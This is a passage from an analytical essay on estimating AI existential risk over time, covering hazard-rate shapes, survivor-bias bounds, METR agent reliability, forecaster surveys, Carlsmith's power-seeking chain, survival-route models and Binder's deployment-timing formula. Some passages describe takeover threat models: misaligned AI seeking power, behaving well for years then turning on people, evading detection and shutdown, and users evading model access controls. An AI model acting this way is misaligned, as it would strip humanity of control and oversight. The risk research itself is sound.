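A rough check with the tournament's medians supports him. If the yearly rate stays constant, the superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction by 2100 becomes 12% over a thousand years, and the experts' 6% becomes 55%. If the rate instead drops after 2100 to 1 in 870,000 a year, the thousand-year figures are 1.1% and 6.1%. Changing the hazard shape changes the thousand-year risk by a factor of nine or more, compared with about five for switching from superforecasters to experts.

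The lowest median, however, comes from a case labeled "post-alignment", which suggests a world where people have already learned to make advanced AI pursue the goals they intend. The highest comes from the causal model without any intervention. If the label does mean that, some of the spread comes from modeling different situations, and the spread overstates how much the models' estimates for our own world differ.

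The tournament also asked about extinction, while the models are about unrecoverable collapse, which some people could survive. Sepulveda-Jimenez includes a parameter to translate one into the other, but using the forecasts barely changes its estimate from the value assumed beforehand. The forecasts contain almost no information about this parameter, so the result depends directly on what the modeler assumes for it.

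### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Sepulveda-Jimenez regards only one rate as empirically identified, the natural background rate of extinction from causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. It comes from *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019), which infers it from how long humans have lasted.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a constant extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so higher rates are almost certainly wrong. At 1 in 87,000 a year the chance would be 10%, so rates above that are only unlikely. Applying the same 10% standard to the genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, gives an upper bound of 1 in 870,000 a year.

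An upper bound of 1 in 870,000 a year adds up to about 0.1% over a thousand years. Fossil estimates of the extinction rate for mammals run as high as 1.8 in a million a year, slightly above that bound, so its exact value deserves some caution. But even doubling the bound would make little difference to any total discussed here.

One objection is that only survivors can look back at their own record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested it by modeling how long a species takes to become capable of science. If a species can get there early by luck, the few that do so in a very dangerous world will have done it quickly and will have a short history. A long history is therefore still evidence of a low rate, and correcting for the survivor effect raises the bounds by less than a factor of two. This reasoning fails only if science takes an almost fixed time, close to the 200,000 years it took us.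 They find this implausible, partly because modern human behavior appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before it spread across Europe and western Asia.

The bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, which excludes AI. The same method barely constrains the risk from AI. About four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT, and by the 10% standard, four years without a catastrophe rule out only hazard rates above 58% a year. The forecaster who began with a 20% probability of living in a dangerous world would lower it only to 19.4% after those four years.

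Nuclear weapons show how far a new danger can exceed the old rate. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 would still have been more than four times their most cautious bound.

### Why the average hazard can fall when no world gets safer

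Over longer periods, survival does become informative, but this can mislead, because the average hazard falls even though the hazard in each world stays constant. For the forecaster who is unsure which kind of world this is, the average hazard starts at 0.2 × 0.937%, or 0.187% a year. By 2100, half of the dangerous worlds have had a catastrophe and all of the safe ones remain. The chance that a surviving world is dangerous has dropped from 20% to 11%, which lowers the average hazard to 0.104% a year. By 2300, it is 0.018%.

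The average hazard falls only because catastrophe tends to strike the dangerous worlds first, so they make up a shrinking share of the worlds that survive. The hazard in a dangerous world is the same 0.937% a year in 2300 as in 2026, even though the falling average looks on a graph like the end of a time of perils.

Statisticians call this effect "heterogeneity" and the hidden differences between cases "frailty". If each world has its own constant rate λ, the average hazard at time t is the mean of λ among the worlds that have survived until then. This average falls at a speed equal to the variance of λ among those worlds, so any uncertainty about a fixed rate makes the average hazard decline.

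*Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a comment on the EA Forum, gives a neat example. If the extinction risk per century is constant but unknown, and every value r from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance of surviving n centuries is

∫₀¹ (1 − r)ⁿ dr = 1/(n + 1)

The risk in the first century is 1/2. If humanity survives that century, the risk in the second is 1/3, then 1/4 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving ten centuries is 1/11, or about 9%. If the risk were known to be 1/2 per century, that chance would be about 0.1%. Uncertainty about the risk alone makes surviving ten centuries almost a hundred times more likely, because the risk may have been low all along.

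The shape of the hazard affects how much a pause in AI development would reduce the risk. Suppose a pause removes all danger until 2100. If the time of perils ends that year whatever people do, the chance of catastrophe by 3026 falls from 10.8% to 0.9%. If the world is simply either dangerous or safe, the pause only delays the risk. Surviving 74 years without danger is no evidence that the world is safe, so the average hazard in 2100 is still 0.187% a year, and the chance of catastrophe by 3026 is still 20%.

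### The same problem in measured data

A falling hazard is hard to tell apart from heterogeneity even for AI agents, which can repeat a task many times.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, gives agents a set of tasks and estimates how long each would take a human. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard of failing for each minute the task would take a human. If so, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, and each agent has a "half-life", as in radioactive decay, which is the length of task it completes half the time. The longest task it can complete with 80% reliability should be about 0.32 times its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, the 80% length was 15 minutes and the half-life was 59 minutes,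 a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after a reanalysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^k). In this curve, k = 1 means a constant hazard and k below 1 means a declining one. The fitted k was below 1 for every AI model, with most near 0.6, and was 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

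He had already warned in a footnote to his 2025 paper that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, the success curve for the whole set will look like a declining hazard even when the hazard is constant within every task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) simulated tasks that varied in difficulty but each had a constant hazard. A Weibull fit to the simulated data gave k = 0.53, a steeper apparent decline than in most real agents. Zhao also proved that the hazard can rise within every task even when the fitted k is below 1. The success curve gives only a lower limit for the true k.

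Running each task twice helps measure how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent succeeds half the time at a given length because it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, it will succeed on both runs 50% of the time. That falls to 25% if each run is a coin flip.

It also shows the shape of the hazard. Two runs of a one-hour task are as risky as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task if the hazard is constant, but riskier if it declines, because the agent goes through the more dangerous early period twice. When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no version of the main analysis showed a clear decline. For several of the most capable models, the estimates suggested a rising hazard.

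That result also depends on the assumption that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption by giving a small open model chains of arithmetic. In one experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain stopped there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a chain of 48. The gap was larger for a second model. The longer chain made the same steps harder, largely because the model had to keep track of longer lists of numbers. If METR's longer tasks have a similar effect, the apparent rise in the hazard could also be an artifact.

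Whether agents' hazard rates rise or fall within a task is therefore still open, despite tens of thousands of recorded runs.

### Forecasters who looked past 2100

The remaining evidence about later centuries is people's judgment. In spring 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. After eight weeks of reading and debate, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%.

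The participants also gave forecasts for a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Bad outcome from AI | Before 2100 | 2100–2200 | 2200–3023 | Whole 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, median chance | 35% | 3% | 1% | 40% |
| Skeptics, median chance | 7.6% | 12% | 20% | 30% |
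| Concerned group, hazard per 100,000 a year | 559 | 47 | 2 | 51 |
| Skeptics, hazard per 100,000 a year | 103 | 139 | 35 | 36 |

The hazard rates are approximate because they combine medians. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, but their median for the whole millennium is 30%.

The two groups' totals for the millennium are close, mostly because the definition of harm is wider. The wider definition reduces the ratio between their forecasts for 2100 from more than 160 to less than 5, and extending the horizon to a thousand years reduces it to 1.3.

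The hazard shapes are very different, though. The concerned group's hazard falls almost three hundredfold after 2200, as in a time of perils. The skeptics' hazard is slightly higher in the 22nd century than in this one, and after 2200 it falls only to about a third of its present level. Neither group expects a constant rate. If the pre-2100 rates continued for a thousand years, the chance of a bad outcome would be 64% for the skeptics and over 99% for the concerned group.

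The difference in timing matches what each group expected of the technology. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Some skeptics expected a long tail of important tasks to keep needing humans, or thought physical abilities would lag behind cognitive ones.

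The concerned group's steep fall in hazard has two possible explanations. They may think that a world that survives the arrival of powerful AI will have made itself safe. Or they may think that AI either turns out to be dangerous or does not, and that everyone will know which by 2200. The forecasts fit both explanations, for the same reason that a success curve cannot show what happens within a task.

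The skeptics' answers about a pause show the effect of the 2100 cutoff. If international agreements halted AI development for at least six months before 2030, the median skeptic would lower their estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 from 0.1% to 0.09%. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that many skeptics expect AI to become very powerful eventually, and that a slowdown would make them more confident that it will not do so this century. So at least part of the reduction is risk delayed until after 2100.

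## One-off estimates of AI catastrophe, and what changes when time is added

Many published estimates of AI catastrophe are single probabilities with no hazard rate behind them. The usual method is to break the catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three steps A, B and C:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

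The rule is exact even if the steps are not independent, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. The formula does not include when a step happens or how long it takes.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It concerns AI systems that can plan, understand their strategic position, and have advanced abilities at or above human level. Six premises must all hold for such systems to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The table gives a reviewer's probabilities, from *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

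| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 90% | 58.5% |
| Useful systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do | 75% | 43.9% |
| Developers deploy power-seeking systems anyway, with serious consequences | 90% | 39.5% |
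| Humans fail to stop them and permanently lose power | 80% | 31.6% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 30.0% |

Carlsmith's own probabilities multiplied to about 5%, an estimate he called "highly-unstable", according to a comment under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. A year later he raised it to more than 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary on the EA Forum. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, asked other researchers for their probabilities. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turned the chain into an interactive model, gives these reviewers' median as 9.15%.

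The 2070 deadline affects the result only through the probabilities people enter. Anyone using the interactive model can choose a later date and raise the probabilities to match without changing the formula.

Carlsmith discusses timing in prose. He thinks early failures might lead to recalls, new laws or even bans, and that rapid progress would leave less time for such corrections. He also warns that a misaligned system, meaning one with goals its designers did not intend, could behave well for years after deployment and then turn against people when circumstances change. A reviewer has to account for all of this in a single probability for the fifth premise.

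### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive AI, and catastrophe requires all four to fail:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
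- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that does aim to destroy humanity.

Suppose someone gives these routes a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of success, each assuming that the earlier routes have failed. The chance that all four fail is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%.

Multiplying the probabilities that each route to survival fails magnifies disagreements about them. An optimist who gives each route a 90% chance of success gets a 0.01% chance of destruction, while a pessimist who gives each 10% gets 65.6%, which is 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues think the optimist's inputs are unreasonable and the chance of destruction is at least 5%.

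The philosopher Leonard Dung, in a commentary on the paper, points out that the two methods tend to err in opposite directions. If a list of survival routes omits one, the product is too high. Dung's example of an omitted route is a world where many powerful AI systems keep each other in check. A chain like Carlsmith's covers only one path to catastrophe, so its product underestimates the total risk. Dung suggests treating the first result as an upper bound and the second as a lower bound. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that their list misses much.

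The bounds hold only if both methods cover the same event, and they can be very loose if the periods differ. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, whereas Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years. A catastrophe by 2070 also falls within the longer period, so 5% by 2070 is still a lower bound on the longer-run risk, but it could be far below that risk if most of the danger comes later. Likewise, 21.6% over thousands of years could be far above the risk by 2070.

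### What the product leaves out

The same product, 21.6%, is compatible with very different chances of catastrophe by 2070. The chance would be about 0.4% if the risk were spread over 3,000 years at a constant hazard rate, but it could be the full 21.6% if the danger were confined to the next few decades.

A one-off estimate also leaves out the order of events. Suppose the hazard of civilization ending from other causes is 0.1% a year. Those causes would come first about 2% of the time if an AI catastrophe were due in 2050, and about 63% of the time if it were due in 3026. Cappelen and colleagues mention that other causes could destroy humanity first, but they leave the adjustment to the reader, and it requires dates that their model doesn't have.

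The order of the survival routes also matters. A ban that collapses after fifty years and a ban that never begins both count as failed bans, but they leave the world in different positions. Safety researchers might have used the fifty years well. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) suggests that funding might instead have dried up, so that the methods for controlling AI are out of date when someone builds it anyway. The next probability in the product has to average over all of these histories.

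Repeated exposure is harder to see in a one-off estimate. If people must keep dangerous systems under control for 3,000 years, a modest-sounding 40% chance that oversight works implies an average failure rate of only about 1 in 3,300 a year. Cappelen and colleagues argue in their preprint that small risks accumulate and that new capabilities will sometimes outpace the safety methods available at the time. But the person supplying the estimate has to add up those risks in their head.

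### The chain rebuilt as a race

Multiplying the probabilities in a chain also leaves no place for a safe outcome that arrives before the catastrophe. Alex Bates, who has taught modeling in health economics, rebuilt a chain like Carlsmith's to include such an outcome. Bates had examined uncertainty about the numbers in such chains in *Dissolving AI Risk*. A companion essay, posted on the EA Forum under the username Froolow, examined the structure of the chains.

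Bates compares Carlsmith's chain to a hurdles race with one runner, in which the only question is whether the runner finishes. In the rebuilt model there are three runners, and the first to finish decides the outcome:

- Out-of-control AI goes through the steps of Carlsmith's chain, and each step now takes time.
- Alignment research may find a solution that removes the risk of out-of-control AI entirely.
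- An unrelated catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a lasting totalitarian regime, may come first. This group also includes deliberate misuse of AI, which the model treats as a single chance with no timing of its own.

The inputs come from Bates's 2022 survey of people who work on or follow AI risk. The model simulates thousands of races, drawing dates at random from the survey answers. It keeps the probability of each step at the survey average, so any change in the result comes from timing. It also assumes someone will invent advanced AI by 2070.

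Adding timing to the survey's numbers lowered the estimated chance of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%. The chance fell because something else happened first in about three of every ten simulated worlds that would have had such a catastrophe.

The respondents' median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. A model that used only the medians would always have the solution arrive three to six years too late. But about a fifth of the responses put alignment before catastrophe, so a simulation that draws on the whole range of dates includes runs where the solution arrives in time. Almost nobody expected a solution before AI itself, so in most of these runs the solution has to come between the invention of dangerous AI and the catastrophe.

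Bates notes that quite a lot of the missing 3.1 percentage points of probability moved to other disasters, such as nuclear war.

The result depends most on the assumption that alignment is a single event that ends the danger completely and permanently. In an exploratory version, Bates also counted a reliable test for misaligned AI as a solution if it came before people exposed the AI to high-risk situations. This change moved much more probability from catastrophe to safety. The definition of success can therefore matter as much as whether the model includes time.

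Bates also assumes that alignment research advances over time, whether or not advanced AI exists yet. In this model, moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk, because researchers get 46 more years. Postponing AI therefore always lowers the risk rather than only moving it later. But if researchers need advanced systems to study, postponing AI would also postpone much of their progress. Bates acknowledges that money or expertise, rather than time, could limit progress.

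The model may also count successful alignment twice. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe may already have allowed for the possibility that researchers solve alignment in time, so letting alignment race against that 10% would lower the risk twice for the same reason. Bates tries to avoid this by keeping trivially easy alignment in the chain and putting only alignment that is hard but possible in the race. It isn't clear that respondents made the same distinction, and Bates concedes that some survey questions were ambiguous. The 6.7% is therefore stronger evidence that timing can matter than it is for the size of the effect.

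### When time raises the estimate

The rebuilt model treats AI that gets through the chain without causing a catastrophe as having defused itself "by sheer good luck", in Bates's phrase. In reality, avoiding catastrophe requires a system that was safe in its first year to be safe in its second too, along with every successor and every rival's version. Including this requirement raises the estimated probability of catastrophe.

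Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone deploys a very powerful AI and, if so, a 20% chance that its first deployment ends in catastrophe. The product is 10%. Time can enter in two ways:

- The deployment is 15 years away, and a permanent solution to alignment arrives at a rate of 3% a year. The chance that none arrives before the deployment is e^(−0.45), or 63.8%, so the estimate falls to 6.4%.
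- No solution is possible, and an AI that gets through its first deployment safely still carries a hazard of 1% a year for the next 50 years. The chance of catastrophe after deployment rises from 20% to 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − e^(−0.5)), or 51.5%, so the estimate rises to 25.7%.

If both apply and the search for a solution continues after deployment, safety and catastrophe compete during those 50 years, as in the three-state model of the first section.

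| What the model includes | Chance of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Product only | 10% |
| A solution may arrive before deployment | 6.4% |
| The AI must stay safe for 50 years after deployment | 25.7% |
| Both, with the search for a solution continuing after deployment | 11.9% |

With both effects included, the estimate is slightly above the original product. In this example, adding time lowers the estimate if the yearly hazard after deployment is below about 0.6%, and raises it if the hazard is higher. A model that includes only the race to a solution can't produce such an increase.

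The reviewer who arrived at 30% made the related criticism that Carlsmith's chain of premises leads people to ask whether a particular system will disempower humanity, when safety requires a stable state in which nobody deploys such a system. The reviewer argued that this state could be hard to reach with many developers over many years, and that very high probabilities for some premises might be justified even though they feel overconfident. Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too much else, such as misuse and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that the stable state matters and that his report could have stressed it more.

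### Does structure get too little scrutiny?

Bates argues more broadly that people who model AI risk debate the numbers and neglect the structure of the models. Bates searched three online forums systematically and found many methods for estimating inputs but only one fully specified model, Carlsmith's. At least one reply to the essay fits this pattern, since it disputed a term for a kind of bad outcome but did not address the race itself.

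Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, had already argued that catastrophe may be the default, with several things needing to go right to prevent it. An estimate can depend heavily on whether one safeguard is enough or all of them are needed. With four independent safeguards that each have a 50% chance of working, the chance of catastrophe is 6.25% if any one is enough and 93.75% if all four must work. Carlsmith had also anticipated the worry that splitting a claim into many steps can bias the answer. In a reply under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he pointed to an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and said that failing to split a claim can hide how many things it requires.

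Structure and numbers are also harder to separate than Bates suggests, because a dependence between safeguards can enter the calculation as a change to one number. Grossi starts with a 50% chance of success for each of the four survival routes, which gives a 6.25% chance of destruction. He then supposes that half of the methods for overseeing AI rely on aligned AI. If alignment has failed, those methods fail too, so the chance that oversight works drops from 50% to 25% and the chance of destruction rises to 9.375%.

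The complaint still has some force in 2026. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, describes both the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the values of key parameters as contested. It finds that analysts usually handle these disputes through narrative or a set of scenarios, without an explicit probability model, which suggests that they neglect parameter values as well as structure.

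Bates's own result only weakly supports the claim that a model's structure matters more than the numbers put into it. Adding time cut the estimate by about a third, while Carlsmith and his reviewer differed by a factor of six using the same chain. Sepulveda-Jimenez's thousand-year estimates, which span a roughly fiftyfold range, suggest that structure matters more over longer periods.

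## Binder's model: waiting for safer AI while other dangers continue

In 2021, Damon Binder proposed a model in which people choose when to deploy AI, unlike Bates's race, where the dates come from survey answers. Binder has a doctorate in physics and studied existential risk at Oxford before moving to biosecurity research, according to his Coefficient Giving staff profile, *Damon Binder*.

In the model, humanity can build and deploy a superintelligent system at any time. An aligned system ends every other danger and lets humanity achieve its full potential, while a misaligned one causes extinction. Until deployment, humanity also faces a background hazard, δ, of extinction from all other causes. The only goal is to maximize the chance of the good outcome, so deaths from ordinary causes during a wait do not count against waiting.

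### When waiting stops paying

Let S(t) be the chance of surviving the background hazard until time t, and P(t) the chance that a system deployed at time t is aligned. The chance of winning is

W(t) = S(t) × P(t)

Waiting raises P, because researchers have longer to make the system safe, but S shrinks at the rate δ. The slope of W is therefore

W′(t) = S(t) × [P′(t) − δP(t)]

and it is positive as long as

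P′(t) / P(t) > δ

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the proportional gain in the chance of alignment exceeds the background hazard. If a year of research raises that chance from 80% to 82%, the proportional gain is 2.5%. That justifies waiting if the background hazard is 1% a year, but not if it is 3%. The rule uses only the current rate of progress, so a later breakthrough could make a long wait worthwhile even when this year's progress is too slow.

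To get a specific date, Binder assumes that AI risk, r = 1 − P, falls exponentially at a rate α. The chance of alignment then rises at the rate αr, and waiting stops paying when αr/(1 − r) = δ. Solving for r gives the risk at which to deploy:

r* = δ / (α + δ)

If AI risk is already below r*, humanity should deploy at once. Otherwise it should wait for ln(r₀/r*)/α years, where r₀ is the risk today. A higher starting risk means a longer wait but does not change the risk humanity should accept when it deploys.

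Suppose AI risk is 20% today and falls at 10% a year. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, r* is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%, and AI risk takes 30 years to fall that far. The total risk is 3.9%, and about three quarters of it comes from other dangers during the wait.

With a background hazard of 1% a year, r* is 9% and the wait is about 8 years. The total risk is 16%, split almost evenly between AI and everything else.

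| Wait before deployment | Total risk if δ = 0.1% a year | Total risk if δ = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 8 years | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| 30 years | 3.9% | 26.7% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 63.2% |

Waiting 30 years is best with the lower hazard but worse than deploying immediately with the higher one. The forecasts of such hazards in earlier sections differ by more than a factor of ten.

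### Why any constant hazard leads to deployment

Under a constant background hazard, humanity is certain to go extinct if it waits forever, so deploying any system with some chance of being aligned is better. Binder concludes that humanity should eventually deploy, however dangerous the system is.

By the same reasoning, if a system has an 80% chance of being aligned today, it is worth waiting at most ln(1/0.8)/δ years for a safer one, because the danger of a longer wait would outweigh the gain from deploying even a perfectly safe system instead. That limit is 223 years if δ is 0.1% a year and 22 years if it is 1%. If the chance of alignment were only 1% and research could not improve it, the best choice would be to deploy immediately and accept a 99% chance of extinction.

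This conclusion depends on superintelligence being the only way out of danger. Suppose humanity also had a 0.1% chance each year of reaching lasting safety without it, and the background hazard were also 0.1% a year. A world that never deploys superintelligence would then have a 50% chance of ending up safe, so humanity should never deploy a system whose chance of being aligned is below 50%. The conclusion also assumes that the background hazard never fades, which the forecasters who believe in a time of perils would reject.

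### Actors with more to fear

Governments and companies may care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A nuclear war could destroy a government without ending the human species, so a government faces a higher δ than humanity does and will accept more AI risk. If it estimates its own hazard at 1% a year, it will deploy after about 8 years, when the AI risk is 9%. If humanity's hazard is only 0.1% a year, deploying then exposes humanity to a total risk of 9.8%, compared with 3.9% for the 30-year wait.

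Binder points out that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase the risk to humanity. The technique might lower AI risk enough for a selfish actor to deploy, but not enough for deployment to be in humanity's interest. In the model, however, AI risk keeps falling, so the selfish actor would soon deploy anyway. Publication does harm only if something, such as an international agreement, would otherwise have stopped that actor in the meantime.

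### McAleese's comparison with other dangers

Binder chose his values for δ to illustrate the model. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) took estimates of the other dangers from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance per century |
|---|---|
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
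| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |

McAleese treats the first five rows as state risks, which accrue with time. Together they add up to only about 0.003% a year. The last three rows are mostly step risks from new technologies, and they combine to about 8% over the century, close to Ord's 10% for AI.

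McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. On these guesses, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as the state risks add. If the state risks were the only other dangers, humanity could postpone superintelligence for a thousand years and face about a 3% risk from them over that time.

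The step risks make long delays more dangerous. An aligned superintelligence that came first could help humanity handle the risks of biotechnology and nanotechnology, but if superintelligence came last, humanity would have to get through those risks without its help and then face AI as well. McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower total risk when AI risk is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and to raise it when AI risk is relatively low.

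Suppose a delay is long enough for humanity to face all 8% of the other step risks first. If AI risk starts at 50%, the delay has to lower it to about 45% to offset the other risks, which would take five years at McAleese's rate of progress. If AI risk starts at 10%, the delay has to lower it to below 2%. If it starts below 8%, no improvement in AI safety is enough.

All the dangers in the table add up to about 0.09% a year if spread evenly over a century, almost the same as Binder's lower value for δ. But step risks need not arrive evenly. A ten-year delay adds little risk if the dangerous biotechnology is thirty years away, and much more if it is five years away. McAleese therefore favours slowing down other risky technologies too, which would make delaying AI safer.

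### What aligned AI would leave unsolved

Binder and McAleese both assume that aligned superintelligence would eliminate the other dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the similar argument that people can leave every problem except alignment to an aligned superintelligence, and discusses when they would still need to prepare early.

One reason for doubt is that an owner may use an aligned system to try to win a war. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the chance of a catastrophe related to human-level AI at 12%, and attributes half of that to cases in which people never lose control of the AI. These include nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely or more severe. Solving alignment would not by itself remove this half of the risk.

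Binder's formula can include dangers that continue after deployment. Suppose aligned AI reduces the background hazard to a fraction k of its former level, and the goal is to survive for some fixed period. Then the hazard that continues whether or not anyone deploys cancels out, and (1 − k)δ, the part that deployment removes, replaces δ in the formula. If aligned AI halves a hazard of 1% a year, the risk at which to deploy falls from 9% to 4.8%, and the wait grows from 8 years to 14. If even aligned AI makes the world more dangerous, because rivals use it against each other, the background hazard gives no reason to deploy.

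### Whether time makes AI safer

The model also assumes that AI risk falls at a steady rate while humanity waits. That rate depends on what researchers can do in the meantime. McAleese expected more researchers and more relevant work as superintelligence approached, but also expected the easiest problems to be solved first. The guess of one percentage point a year is based on the assumption that these effects roughly cancel out.

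Gan notes that stronger models can make safety research more productive, which is an argument for pausing later. But development before a later pause would go ahead without the protection that research during an earlier pause would have provided.

If a pause denies researchers the models they need to study, α could be much lower than 10% a year. Suppose it is 2%, with the same starting risk of 20%. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the wait grows from 30 years to 72, and total risk rises from 3.9% to 11.4%. With a background hazard of 1%, humanity should deploy once AI risk is 33% or lower, which means deploying immediately. Slower safety research can therefore justify accepting more risk from AI, because each year of waiting reduces that risk by less.

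AI risk could rise during a wait. McAleese describes a "hardware overhang", in which computing power keeps getting cheaper until small groups can afford to build a superintelligence. More groups could mean more competition and less money for safety teams. A great-power war that doesn't end civilization could also raise AI risk by making cooperation on safety harder. If such a war has a 1% chance of starting each year and would double AI risk, the risk of war offsets about a tenth of the benefit of research that lowers AI risk by 10% a year.

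### AI that raises the background hazard

The formula for r* treats δ as unrelated to AI. But AI models already in use could make engineered pandemics or nuclear war more likely while humanity waits for a safer superintelligence.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top forecasters on the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the experts' median estimate as 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

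A test score may be a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading AI models with their safety filters off, and the rest had only the internet. Few people completed the core tasks, with 5.2% of the AI group succeeding and 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps, and a pooled analysis suggested that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by about 40%, though the range ran from a modest decrease to well over double the rate without AI.

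*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. This estimate assumes that AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The trial found no sign of such an increase, but too few people finished to rule one out. It also used AI models that are now more than a year old, while the forecasts concern what later models might do.

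More recent evidence concerns attempts rather than successes. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed it had disrupted five cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more capable. Anthropic saw the cases as evidence that states of concern were behind significant research efforts and routinely evaded its access controls, but not as a sign that an attack was imminent.

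An epidemic that kills 100,000 people falls far short of extinction, so these percentages cannot be used directly in Binder's formula. Suppose one such epidemic in a hundred would end civilization. The increase the experts estimate, from 0.3% to 1.5% a year, then adds only 0.012 percentage points to δ. If δ starts at 0.1%, the best wait shortens from 30 years to 29. If one in ten would end civilization, the best wait shortens to 22 years.

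The effect is larger if the hazard keeps growing. Suppose δ starts at 0.1% a year and grows by 10% a year as AI tools improve and spread. The best wait is then about 15 years, and the total risk is 7.7%. Waiting the full 30 years would raise the total to 18%. But if a pause also stopped δ from growing, the best wait would return to 30 years and the total risk to 3.9%. Pausing AI development as a whole therefore allows a longer wait than postponing only superintelligence while weaker models continue to improve.

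Safeguards can also keep δ down. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, experts put the yearly epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers.

For nuclear war, the evidence is mainly expert opinion. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 US security practitioners between April and July 2026. Of these, 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% expected it to reduce that risk. Among the 42 who answered the nuclear questions, the most feared outcome was accidental use. In one scenario, an AI system gives a false warning during a crisis and leaders have too little time to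 check it. The survey recruited people through professional networks, so it probably overrepresents those who already worry about AI.

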